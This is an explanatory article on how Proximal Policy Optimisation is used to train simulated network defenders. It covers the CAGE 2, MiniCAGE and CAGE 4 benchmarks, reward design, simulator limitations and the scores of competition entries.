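# Proximal Policy Optimisation in Cyber Defence and Vulnerability Discovery: What the Security Benchmarks Show

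## What is PPO, and how is a security task put to it?

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, in which a program learns to make better decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Security researchers have since used it to train agents that defend simulated computer networks, to guide software testing and to probe malware detectors. PPO differs from its predecessors in one short formula, which removes the incentive to change the program's behaviour a lot in a single update.

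### A defender that learns from penalties

In one example task, a program called the agent guards an office network of a dozen or so hosts (machines), some of which an intruder may control. At each step, the agent receives the latest alerts and picks one action: wait, investigate a host, or restore a host by wiping it and installing a clean image. Restoring a host removes the intruder from it but also interrupts whoever was working there. Then the intruder acts, the network changes, and the next step begins.

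Each of these pieces has a standard name. The state is the full truth about the network at a given moment, including which hosts the intruder controls. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the alerts. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action. An episode is one complete run, often 100 steps long in network-defence research, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The policy is the learned rule, in practice a neural network, that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Nobody labels the right action at any step, which is the main difference from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the answers attached.

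Rewards in defence tasks are mostly penalties. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) to security, and ran their own experiments in MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation of the CAGE 2 network-defence competition. A MiniCAGE defender loses 0.1 points per step for each ordinary user machine the intruder controls, 1 point per step for each more important enterprise machine, and 10 points whenever the intruder disrupts the critical server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a host. Leaving a user machine infected for ten steps therefore loses as many points as restoring it once, provided the intruder does nothing further from that machine, so the defender has to learn when that is likely.

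Most algorithms also give earlier rewards more weight than later ones. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At the usual setting of 0.99, a 10-point loss fifty steps away counts as a loss of about 6 points now. At 0.9, it would count as about 0.05, so the agent would have almost no reason to prevent it.

### Why the true state stays out of reach

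The textbook model for problems of this type is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. Its central assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent in an MDP observes the state itself. Chess comes close to this, since nearly everything that matters is on the board.

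Defending a network is a worse fit. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out that real attackers do not take turns with the defender, that much of the network is hidden from the defender, and that the defender never definitively wins. The limited view determines which model to use. An intruder may hold a stolen password or have left a way back in without any alert showing it, so two networks can produce identical alerts even though quite different things are about to happen in them. The Markov property may still hold for the full state, but it does not hold for the defender's observations.

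A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation by adding to the MDP an observation function that determines what the agent observes in each state. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) treats the CAGE tasks as POMDPs in which the defender gets delayed, partial alerts and never receives the attacker's internal state or plans, even in training. In MiniCAGE, the observation gives the intruder's access to each host as none, user level, privileged or "unknown", and the defender can spend a step on an Analyse action to find out more. In 5% of cases, an exploit does not appear in the defender's next observation.

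A policy that reacts only to the latest alerts cannot use earlier ones to infer the hidden part of the state. Designers commonly address this by stacking the last few observations into one input or by using a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The *PPO* manual page of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library that many of these studies use, recommends trying stacking first because it is simpler and usually competitive. MiniCAGE builds in a little memory, using one number per host to distinguish a current scan from an earlier one. McFadden and colleagues judged that 40 of the 66 security papers they reviewed left partial observability wholly or partly untreated, and that eight of those 40 acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it.

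### Policy gradients, advantage and the value network

PPO is a policy gradient method. The policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities and observes the result. The update raises the scores of actions that turned out well and lowers the scores of those that turned out badly.

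*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a small example. Four actions have equal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The agent draws the first and receives a reward of 1. The gradient, the direction in which to shift the scores, is then +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. A reward of 2 would double all four numbers, and a negative reward would flip their signs.

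When every reward is a penalty, as in that last case, raw rewards make every action look bad. Policy gradient methods therefore use the advantage, A, which is the return the agent can expect after taking an action minus the return it can expect on average from the same situation under its current policy. Suppose the defender loses another 12 points on average from here, but only 10 if it restores the infected host. The advantage of Restore is +2, even though both returns are negative.

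The average has to come from somewhere, and a second neural network, the value network, supplies it by learning to predict the return from each observation. Researchers call such a pair an actor-critic design, with the policy as actor and the value network as critic. PPO estimates the advantage from a series of one-step surprises:

surprise = reward + γ × (predicted value of the next situation) − (predicted value of this one)

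The estimate for an action adds up the surprises from that step onward, shrinking each later one by a further factor of γλ. The setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how much the estimate relies on the value network. When λ is near 0, the estimate uses little beyond the network's next prediction, which may be wrong, while near 1 it uses mainly the rewards received, which vary widely between episodes.

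The remaining question is how far each update should move the policy. OpenAI wrote in its 2017 release post that progress is hopelessly slow if the step is too small, and that noise takes over or performance collapses if it is too large. A collapse is hard to recover from because the policy gathers its own training data. If one unlucky update teaches a defender to restore every machine in turn, its next batch of experience will consist almost entirely of restores. An older method, Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), sets a hard limit on the KL divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the old policy and the new one. This works, but each update requires solving a constrained optimisation problem with second-order approximations. PPO pursues the same aim with ordinary gradient steps.

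### The clipped objective

Let r be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it when it collected the data. An r of 1 means no change. PPO maximises the mean, over all the steps in a batch, of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any r below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any r above 1 + ε by 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Other objectives can fill the same slot in the algorithm, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, but people who say PPO nearly always mean this one.

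In the defender example, the old policy restored the host with probability 0.20 for some pattern of alerts. Partway through an update, that probability has risen to 0.30, so r = 1.5. If the advantage was +2, the unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the probability rises further, so this step of experience contributes no gradient. If the advantage was −2, the two products are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped value, −3.0, which increases as the probability falls, so the gradient keeps lowering the probability of Restore. The table adds the two cases in which the probability has fallen.

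| Probability of Restore | r | A | r × A | Clipped r × A | Term used | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | down |
| 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | up |
| 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

The clipping is deliberately one-sided. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as conservative, since it applies only where a larger change would appear to improve the objective and does not limit corrections. A bad action can become more likely, as in the second row, because one network handles all observations, so an adjustment made for one pattern of alerts also shifts the probabilities for others.

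Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping contributes on seven simulated robot tasks, with three independent training runs (seeds) on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task.

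### One training cycle

PPO alternates between gathering experience and learning from it. With the default settings of Stable-Baselines3 and a single copy of the simulated network, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The current policy plays for 2,048 steps, or about twenty episodes of 100 steps. The program stores every observation, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to the action it took. These stored probabilities are the denominators of r.
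2. The value network predicts the return at each step, and the program computes an advantage for every action. Stable-Baselines3 also rescales the advantages within each minibatch, a detail that OpenAI did not document. An advantage of +2 then means roughly two standard deviations better than the average action in the minibatch.
3. The program shuffles the 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches of 64 and makes one small adjustment to the policy for each. On the first minibatch r equals 1 everywhere and the clipping has no effect. It begins to bind as the policy drifts away from the one that gathered the data.
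4. The same adjustments train the value network, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns.
5. After ten passes through the data, 320 adjustments in all, the program discards the batch. The new policy becomes the old one, and the next cycle starts.

Bates and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues both trained for 2.5 million steps in MiniCAGE, which is about 1,200 such cycles. PPO saves effort by reusing each batch ten times. The plain policy gradient method makes one update per batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates without restraint often changed the policy destructively.

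The full objective also includes an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for one that chooses uniformly at random. A small bonus keeps a defender from settling on a policy such as always waiting before it has tried much else. Schulman and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 on Atari games and left it out in their main robot experiments. Martinez and colleagues used 0.01 for their network defenders, while McFadden and colleagues used none.

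### What clipping does not do

Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped objective. The unclipped objective only approximates the true gain in return, because it scores the new policy on the situations that the old policy encountered. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, show that the clipped objective is not a lower bound on the true gain, so an update that raises it can still make the policy worse. The theory behind TRPO does include a lower bound on the true gain. For updates like PPO's, Lascu and colleagues cite a proof of convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes but the policy may not be good.

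The ratio r can leave its range despite clipping. Once the ratio for a step of experience crosses the limit in the favoured direction, that step contributes no gradient, so nothing pulls its ratio back while updates from other steps keep changing the shared network. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proved that a ratio already outside the range can move further out. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, cite ratios as high as 40 in some tasks. A ratio of 40 would, for example, raise an action's probability from 2% to 80% within a single cycle.

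A ratio close to 1 can also hide a large change in the policy. Suppose the old policy waits with probability 0.5, investigates with 0.3 and restores with 0.2. The new policy might keep Restore at 0.2 but move nearly all the weight from waiting to investigating. For a step on which the agent restored, r is 1 and doesn't reflect the change. Xie and colleagues note that this is an extreme case about one data point, and that over a large batch clipping does aim to limit the average difference between the two policies. Stable-Baselines3 nevertheless offers a KL limit, off by default, with the remark that "clipping is not enough to prevent large update".

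It is less clear how much this guarantee matters in practice. Lascu and colleagues built a variant with the missing guarantee, and it performed about as well as ordinary PPO on a range of standard tasks. Xie and colleagues report that their variant beats PPO, most of all with large and deep networks. Agents that defend computer networks tend to use small neural networks (two layers of 64 units in McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE experiments), so the lack of a formal guarantee is probably not their biggest weakness.

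Security tasks expose a more serious gap. The ratio r compares the defender's new policy with its old one and does not include the attacker. From the defender's side, the attacker's behaviour is part of the transition function, which the theory assumes is fixed. If the attacker changes tactics, the advantages in the last batch describe the old environment, and even small updates based on them move the defender towards the wrong policy. Training can continue against the new attacker, but limiting the size of each policy change does not guarantee how well the existing policy will perform against an attacker it has not encountered.

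### Masks, hierarchies and teams

Many actions are invalid at a given moment, such as placing a decoy on a host with no decoys left to place. Action masking removes them before the agent chooses. Suppose the third action is invalid in Huang and Ontañón's four-action example. The program replaces that action's score with −100,000,000 before the softmax, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The gradient after drawing the first action becomes +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The invalid action is therefore never chosen and does not affect what the network learns. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the result is still a proper policy gradient for the masked policy.

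The alternative to masking invalid choices is to let the agent make them and penalise it. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods with PPO in a small real-time strategy game, where the agent had to pick a unit and send it to harvest resources. On the largest map, a random pick selected a usable unit about once in 290 tries. Agents trained with a mask reached an average return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents trained with penalties matched this only on the smallest map, at the best of four penalty levels, and never averaged more than 1 on the other maps. However, the masked agents came to depend on the mask. When the experimenters removed it after training, the return fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest.

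According to Martinez and colleagues, earlier cyber-defence systems often relied on masks or extra rewards, with rules that experts had written by hand. Such rules need care in a partially observable task, because a mask that allowed Restore only on hosts the intruder actually controls would reveal what the defender is supposed to work out. *Maskable PPO*, from the Stable-Baselines3 add-on SB3-Contrib, has masking built in and otherwise behaves like standard PPO.

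Hierarchical PPO handles a long list of actions by splitting each decision into two steps. An upper policy picks the kind of task, such as investigation or recovery, and a lower policy specialised in that task picks the action. Each policy has fewer options to choose from, but the designer has to decide beforehand how to divide the decision.

A large computer network may need several defenders, each with a view of its own part. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train such a team. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's policy and value network receive only that agent's local observation. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the value network also receives information about the whole environment. The value network is used only during training, so the finished policies still run on local observations alone. Both methods assume that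 the agents share one reward, so they suit a team of defenders but do not address a contest between defender and attacker.

### DQN and GRPO

PPO learns a policy directly, whereas value-based methods derive one from predicted returns. The best-known value-based method in security research is the deep Q-network (DQN). It learns to predict the return that would follow each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random exploration. DQN can also learn repeatedly from stored experience, while PPO discards each batch after training on it.

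DQN needs a finite list of actions to compare. Schulman and colleagues remarked that it worked well on games with discrete actions but had no comparable record on continuous control, such as setting the torques of a robot's joints. This argument for PPO does not apply to network defence, where the list of actions is finite, and researchers use both algorithms. Bates and colleagues, for example, ran their main experiments with PPO and repeated them with DQN. When a security paper reports a finding about "reinforcement learning", the algorithm tested may well be DQN.

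Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO for training language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems trained with it. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value network. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* points out. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also subtracts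 a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

GRPO does without the value network to save memory, since a language model's value network is typically as large as the model itself, according to the same report. In exchange, it needs far more samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A network defender has little to gain from this trade because its value network can be small. One with two layers of 64 units that reads MiniCAGE's 78-number observation has fewer than ten thousand parameters. A defender also makes a hundred linked decisions per episode and needs credit for each one, whereas GRPO in its simplest form gives a whole answer a single score.

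### Why security researchers adopted it

Bates and colleagues call PPO one of the most widely used algorithms for training cyber-defence agents. Schulman and colleagues compared it with other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learners, in 30 games. ACER, a far more complicated algorithm, had the best final performance in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO. OpenAI said it made PPO its default because it was easy to use and performed well.

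OpenAI published working code along with the algorithm, and Stable-Baselines3 later reduced the work to a few lines that name the environment, create the model and call the training function. The library's PPO accepts discrete actions directly, which suits a defender choosing from a fixed list. Martinez and colleagues gave it all 145 actions of CAGE 2, one for every combination of a command and a target. The library's PPO also runs well on ordinary CPUs, so a security group can start without special hardware.

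The default settings help too. Bates and colleagues did not search for better ones, because the library's defaults "proved sufficient" for both PPO and DQN. Martinez and colleagues, and McFadden and colleagues, stayed close to them, with the same learning rate (0.0003), steps per cycle (2,048), discount factor and clipping range. These values match the ones that Schulman and colleagues chose in 2017 for simulated robots learning to run and hop. They are tolerable for network defence but not necessarily right for it. In MiniCAGE, McFadden and colleagues saw performance change drastically when they altered just one of them.

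## What do the network-defence benchmarks ask an agent to do?

Researchers train most network defenders in simulation, most often in CAGE 2. CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) is a series of four public challenges from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. All four run on the CybORG simulator. The first challenge came out in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. Both use the same network map, but CAGE 2 gives the attacker and the defender more actions, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). The third challenge moved to a network of drones, and the fourth returned to office-style networks on a larger scale.

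### CAGE 2: the network, the attackers and the actions

The defender in CAGE 2, called the blue agent, protects a small network that supports a factory. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 13 hosts in three subnets, which are sections separated by firewalls. The user subnet contains five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet contains three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet contains three more hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to run.

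The attacker, or red agent, begins every episode in full control of one user machine, User0, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine. The attacker has to work through the user and enterprise subnets to reach the operational server. On each machine along the way, it first gains limited access and then full control.

Three scripts can play the attacker. B-line has a map of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no map, so it explores, trying to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone. The organisers ran each defender against each script for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps).

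The defender picks one of 145 actions per step. Sleep, which does nothing, and Monitor, which sweeps the whole network for alerts, need no target. The other 143 come from eleven types of action, each of which can target any of 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely. Remove evicts an intruder that has only limited access, while Restore also works against one with full control. The remaining eight types each place a different decoy, a fake service that traps the intruder, though some decoys have no effect on some hosts.

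The defender receives a 52-bit observation, with four bits for each host. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++* developer guide, the four bits distinguish a quiet host, a scan, an exploit detected in the previous turn, an exploit detected earlier, and a host on which the defender has used Remove. The Remove code appears whether or not the action worked. Scans always appear in the observation, and most exploits appear 95% of the time.

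The rewards are the same penalties as in MiniCAGE, so a perfect episode scores zero.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Intruder fully controls a user machine or an ordinary operational host | −0.1 per host, every step |
| Intruder fully controls an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 per server, every step |
| Defender uses Restore | −1 each time |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | −10 |

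User0 does not count, because the defender cannot clean it. According to the Turing Institute's guide, the 10-point penalty recurs every step until the defender restores the operational server. Together with the penalty for the attacker's control of the server, ten steps of disruption therefore lose the defender about as many points as 110 restores.

### Eight steps from the defender's side

The following invented episode illustrates these rules. The attacker resembles B-line, and the defender is competent but a little too sparing with its actions.

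| Step | Latest alert | Defender's action | What happens on the network | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Sleep | Intruder surveys the user subnet | 0 |
| 2 | None | Sleep | Intruder scans User1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scan on User1 | Decoy on User1 | Intruder gains limited access to User1 | 0 |
| 4 | Exploit on User1 | Remove on User1 | Intruder takes full control of User1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | Remove used on User1 | Sleep | Intruder scans an enterprise server | −0.1 |
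| 6 | Scan on the server | Analyse User1 | Intruder gains limited access to the server | −0.1 |
| 7 | Exploit on the server; intruder confirmed on User1 | Restore the server | Intruder loses the server | −1.1 |
| 8 | Intruder confirmed on User1 | Restore User1 | Intruder falls back to User0 | −1.0 |

The return after eight steps is −2.4. Much of the loss comes from how CAGE 2 resolves conflicting actions. Both sides choose their actions from the same starting state, and neither sees the other's choice until the step is over. If the actions conflict on a host, a fixed rule determines which one succeeds. An exploit beats a decoy placed in the same step, so the decoy in step 3 came too late. Taking full control beats Remove, so Remove failed in step 4, and the alert in step 5 did not show that it had failed. Restore beats an attempt to take full control, which saved the server in step 7.

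If the defender had restored User1 in step 4, it would have lost 1 point and immediately pushed the intruder back to User0. Remove carries no penalty, but it helps only if the intruder is slow to follow up. The defender has to learn from the returns how often the intruder is slow, which depends on the script the intruder follows.

### Bugs in CAGE 2, and MiniCAGE

The released program did not always follow the published rules. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) found that the program treated one type of decoy as another, that only some exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that on certain hosts the defender's observations omitted far more attacks than they should have. The program also reported every Remove as a success. A defender trained on this version could have learned to exploit the faults, or to avoid actions that should have worked.

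Emerson and colleagues released a repaired version of CAGE 2 together with MiniCAGE. MiniCAGE replaces the eight decoy actions for each host with one that deploys the strongest decoy available. It also adds records of scans and decoys to the observation and lets researchers train the attacker. Its main attraction is its speed, which was about 15 times that of the original in the smallest of four timing tests and 800 to 950 times with many copies running in parallel on a single processor.

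Emerson and colleagues tested whether the two versions behave alike by pairing three scripted defenders with the two active attackers and running each pair for 500 episodes. Total rewards in the two environments had a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that the ordinary dynamics match, although scripted defenders might never reach the unusual simulator states that a learning agent finds.

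### What CAGE 4 changed

Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, explain that CAGE 4 uses a team of defenders because a single defender choosing among every action on every host becomes impractical as the network grows. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* documentation describes a military base and its contractors, with four networks joined by the internet. Two deployed networks have two security zones each, the headquarters has three, and the contractor network has one. One blue agent defends each deployed zone, and a fifth defends the whole headquarters. No agent defends the contractor network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold.

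The network layout varies between episodes, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines in each zone, so a policy cannot memorise which host matters. An agent defending one zone receives 92 numbers per step, and the headquarters agent receives 210. These numbers include the mission phase, the alerts for each host, the firewall settings and an 8-bit message from each of the other four agents. The agents can also block or allow traffic between zones. Episodes last 500 steps, five times as long as the longest in CAGE 2, and the official score is the mean over 100 episodes.

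Simulated users, called green agents, matter much more in CAGE 4 than in CAGE 2. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how they produced false alarms in CAGE 2. CAGE 4 has one on every host, and most of the scoring depends on them. The team loses points when a user cannot work, cannot reach a service, or connects to a compromised one, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Users can also let an attacker in, for instance by opening a phishing email.

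The penalties change with the mission. In the first phase, the team loses 1 point when a user in Operational Zone A cannot do local work. When the mission moves to that zone, the team loses 10 points for the same failure. The zone's agent therefore has a reason to clean up suspicious hosts before the mission moves there.

Actions now take time, which strengthens that reason. Blocking traffic takes one step, Analyse and placing a decoy take two, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. An agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun. A host's user cannot work during a Restore, so a single Restore in Operational Zone A could lose up to 50 points during the zone's mission and about 5 before it. The simulator also deducts a point for each Restore. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the documentation's reward tables omit this penalty.

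### Other simulators

Yawning Titan is far more abstract. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced it. It models a network as nodes and links, and each node has a vulnerability score that affects how easily an attack succeeds. A computer without a firewall, for example, would have a high score. The attacker spreads from compromised nodes to their neighbours, and the defender's options include restoring a node, isolating it or adding a deceptive one. Users can change the network's layout and most of the rules. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, objects that neither side's actions correspond to realistic ones.

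Its default rewards, which Bates and colleagues reproduce in part, show how many choices a designer has to make. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a node, 8 for adding a deceptive node and 10 for isolating a node, and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. It also loses a point for each compromised node, but only once more than 30% of the network is compromised. Under these rules alone, a defender with three of its ten nodes compromised could do nothing and gain points. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values and used simpler reward functions in their own experiments.

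Unlike CAGE, which trains a defender, the standard versions of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and NASim (the Network Attack Simulator) train an attacker. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) notes that CyberBattleSim's defender follows a preset random process and that NASim has no active defender. An extension of CyberBattleSim adds a defender that can learn. NetSecGame is a game server to which both attackers and defenders connect. According to Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* release notes, the server can reshuffle network addresses between episodes and, given the same seed, replay an episode exactly.

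Frustration with CAGE 2 led to the development of CyberWheel. It includes an emulator, which runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, whereas a simulator only models their behaviour. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) report in *The MAL Simulator* that the defender can only add and remove decoys. They also found no way to add a custom attacker, but *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* lists CyberWheel as supporting a learning agent on each side. The two papers may refer to different versions.

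| Environment | What it models | Who acts | Emulated counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Factory network of 13 hosts | One learning defender, scripted attacker, simulated users | Not public |
| MiniCAGE | The CAGE 2 network in lighter code | Defender and attacker, either of which can learn | None |
| CAGE 4 | Military networks with eight zones | Five learning defenders, scripted attackers, simulated users | Not public |
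| Yawning Titan | Abstract graph of nodes | One learning defender, scripted attacker | None |
| CyberBattleSim | Graph of hosts with services and firewall rules | Learning attacker, preset defender | None |
| NASim | Network undergoing a penetration test | Learning attacker, no defender | Yes, through the extension NASimEmu |
| NetSecGame | Network whose addresses can change | Attackers and defenders | None in the release notes |
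| CyberWheel | Routers, subnets and hosts | Learning defender; accounts of the attacker differ | Yes |

### What the simulators leave out

Time is the least realistic part of most of these environments, because real attackers do not take turns. A simulator advances in steps and needs a rule for what happens within each one. Bates and colleagues point out that if an intruder takes a node and the defender restores it in the same step, neither the next observation nor the reward records the intrusion. CAGE 4's action durations are an improvement, but time still advances in equal steps for every agent.

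The attackers are also predictable. B-line and Meander follow fixed rules, and the standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its next move from a fixed table of probabilities. A defender can therefore do well by learning how one script behaves.

The benchmarks' alerts are also cleaner than those in practice. Rice and colleagues describe the alerts that reach a real security team as mostly noise. CAGE 2 reports every scan. In CAGE 4, a user's action sets off a false alert 1% of the time, so even the largest possible layout, with 112 defended hosts, produces about one false alert per step for the whole defending team.

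Finally, the benchmarks measure success with a single number. CAGE 2 penalises a Restore action as much as a step with one enterprise server lost. A real organisation might rank them differently, and two defenders with the same return can leave a network in different conditions.

Researchers accept these simplifications because reinforcement learning needs an enormous amount of practice. If every action took 30 seconds on a single emulated network, the 2.5 million steps of one MiniCAGE training run would take about 2.4 years, and Bates and colleagues made 25 runs for each setting. Nyberg and colleagues had built an emulated network for this kind of research, but executing actions and collecting data took too long for them to train on it directly, so they wrote a simulator. Training on a live network would be worse, because an untrained agent restores and isolates machines more or less at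 random. Fixed attackers and a single reward also help training by giving the learning algorithm a stable target and a clear signal.

### Advice on building better environments

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good training environment. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) turned the discussion into guidelines in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They argue that the harder problem is expressing network defence as a learning task, and that algorithms such as PPO and DQN are not the main bottleneck.

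They divide the difference between training and deployment into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between how hosts, users and attackers behave in the imitation network and how they behave in a real one. The modelling gap comes from how that network is translated into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A designer could close the first gap and still fail on the second. For example, an agent trained on perfectly emulated machines would learn little of use if its observations directly showed which hosts the intruder controlled.

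Hicks and colleagues call such information a "magic" observation, because no monitoring tool could supply it. They recommend building observations from the logs and alerts that a real defender would have, and cite CyberWheel as a good example. They also advise designers to mask invalid actions and to show the effects of valid ones wherever a real defender could see them. CAGE 2's Remove action does not meet the second recommendation, because its code in the observation is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

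They advise designers to give actions realistic durations, avoid turns where possible, and, where turns are unavoidable, test how much a trained policy depends on the order of play. They also want designers to justify the episode length. An intruder may sit in a network for months before acting, and training on 100-step episodes doesn't reward a defender for preparing for that. They suggest using varied attack scripts that can switch strategy, or attackers that learn alongside the defender.

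The guidelines recommend basing rewards on a few signals tied directly to the goal rather than on a long list of hand-tuned penalties, which an agent may learn to exploit. They also recommend several independent training runs and direct measurements of the network, such as which hosts were compromised and how often, in addition to the average return.

These are expert judgements, and some have stronger evidence than others. The advice on rewards draws on experiments by some of the same researchers, while the guidelines describe the handling of time as an open problem. Some recommendations also conflict. Emulated machines and learning attackers make the task more realistic but also slower and less stable. Hicks and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the smallest version of a problem that preserves its essential decisions, checking it against real or emulated systems, and then adding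 realism.

### Adding patching and isolation to CAGE 2

In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) tried to make the list of actions more realistic. Human defenders often install security updates or disconnect a machine, but CAGE 2 allows neither, so Tholl and colleagues added Patch, Isolate and Unisolate. They removed Monitor, which already runs automatically after each step, and the decoys, which they considered better suited to a separate, permanent installation.

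The Patch action raises a host's patch score by 0.3, and the score sets the chance that an attack on the host fails. Every attack lowers the score by 0.35, slightly more than one patch adds. Real updates do not wear off like this, but the rule stops the defender from patching every host once and then ignoring it. The Isolate action cuts a host off completely, at a penalty of 0.2 for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise machine and 0.5 for an operational one. An intruder on an isolated host stays there and can resume as soon as the defender reconnects it, unless the defender has used Remove or Restore first.

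PPO reached a roughly equivalent policy in the original and extended environments, so the new actions did not prevent learning. Tholl and colleagues also compared PPO with DQN under many settings. The best PPO setting averaged about −48 and the best DQN setting about −108. However, each run lasted 4,800 steps (150 episodes of 32), and Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may not have finished learning. DQN was at a particular disadvantage because its store of past experience held at most 300 entries, compared with up to 200,000 in the one Bates and colleagues used.

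## How well do PPO-trained defenders score?

On CAGE 2, the best PPO-trained defenders lose between 11 and 17 points in a 100-step episode, while a defender that does nothing loses about 1,000. CAGE 4 has been harder for them. Entries built on hand-written rules took the first four places in its competition, and a later PPO system with a much better score uses a hand-written rule for part of every decision.

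### The CAGE 2 competition

A defender's competition score is the sum of its average returns in nine settings (three attackers, each at three episode lengths). Almost every entry got a perfect score of zero against the Sleep attacker, so the ranking depended on the other six settings.

Kiely and colleagues sorted the entries into four classes. In the single-agent class, one policy network handles every situation. A hierarchical agent has several policy networks and a selector that picks one, typically the one trained against the attacker that seems to be present. In an ensemble, several networks vote and the agent takes the most popular action. The fourth class covers all entries without a deep neural network. Its only member used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing each action.

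The top six entries all trained their networks with PPO. Hierarchical agents did best in most settings, followed by ensembles and then single agents. The tree-search entry scored lowest and ran so slowly that the organisers could complete only two episodes per setting.

The winner was CARDIFF, a hierarchical agent that scored −54.57. It has two PPO policies, one trained against B-line and the other against Meander, and a hand-written rule for choosing between them (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The table compares CARDIFF with the organisers' baselines and with three of the entries that a team at Apple describes in *Beyond CAGE*.

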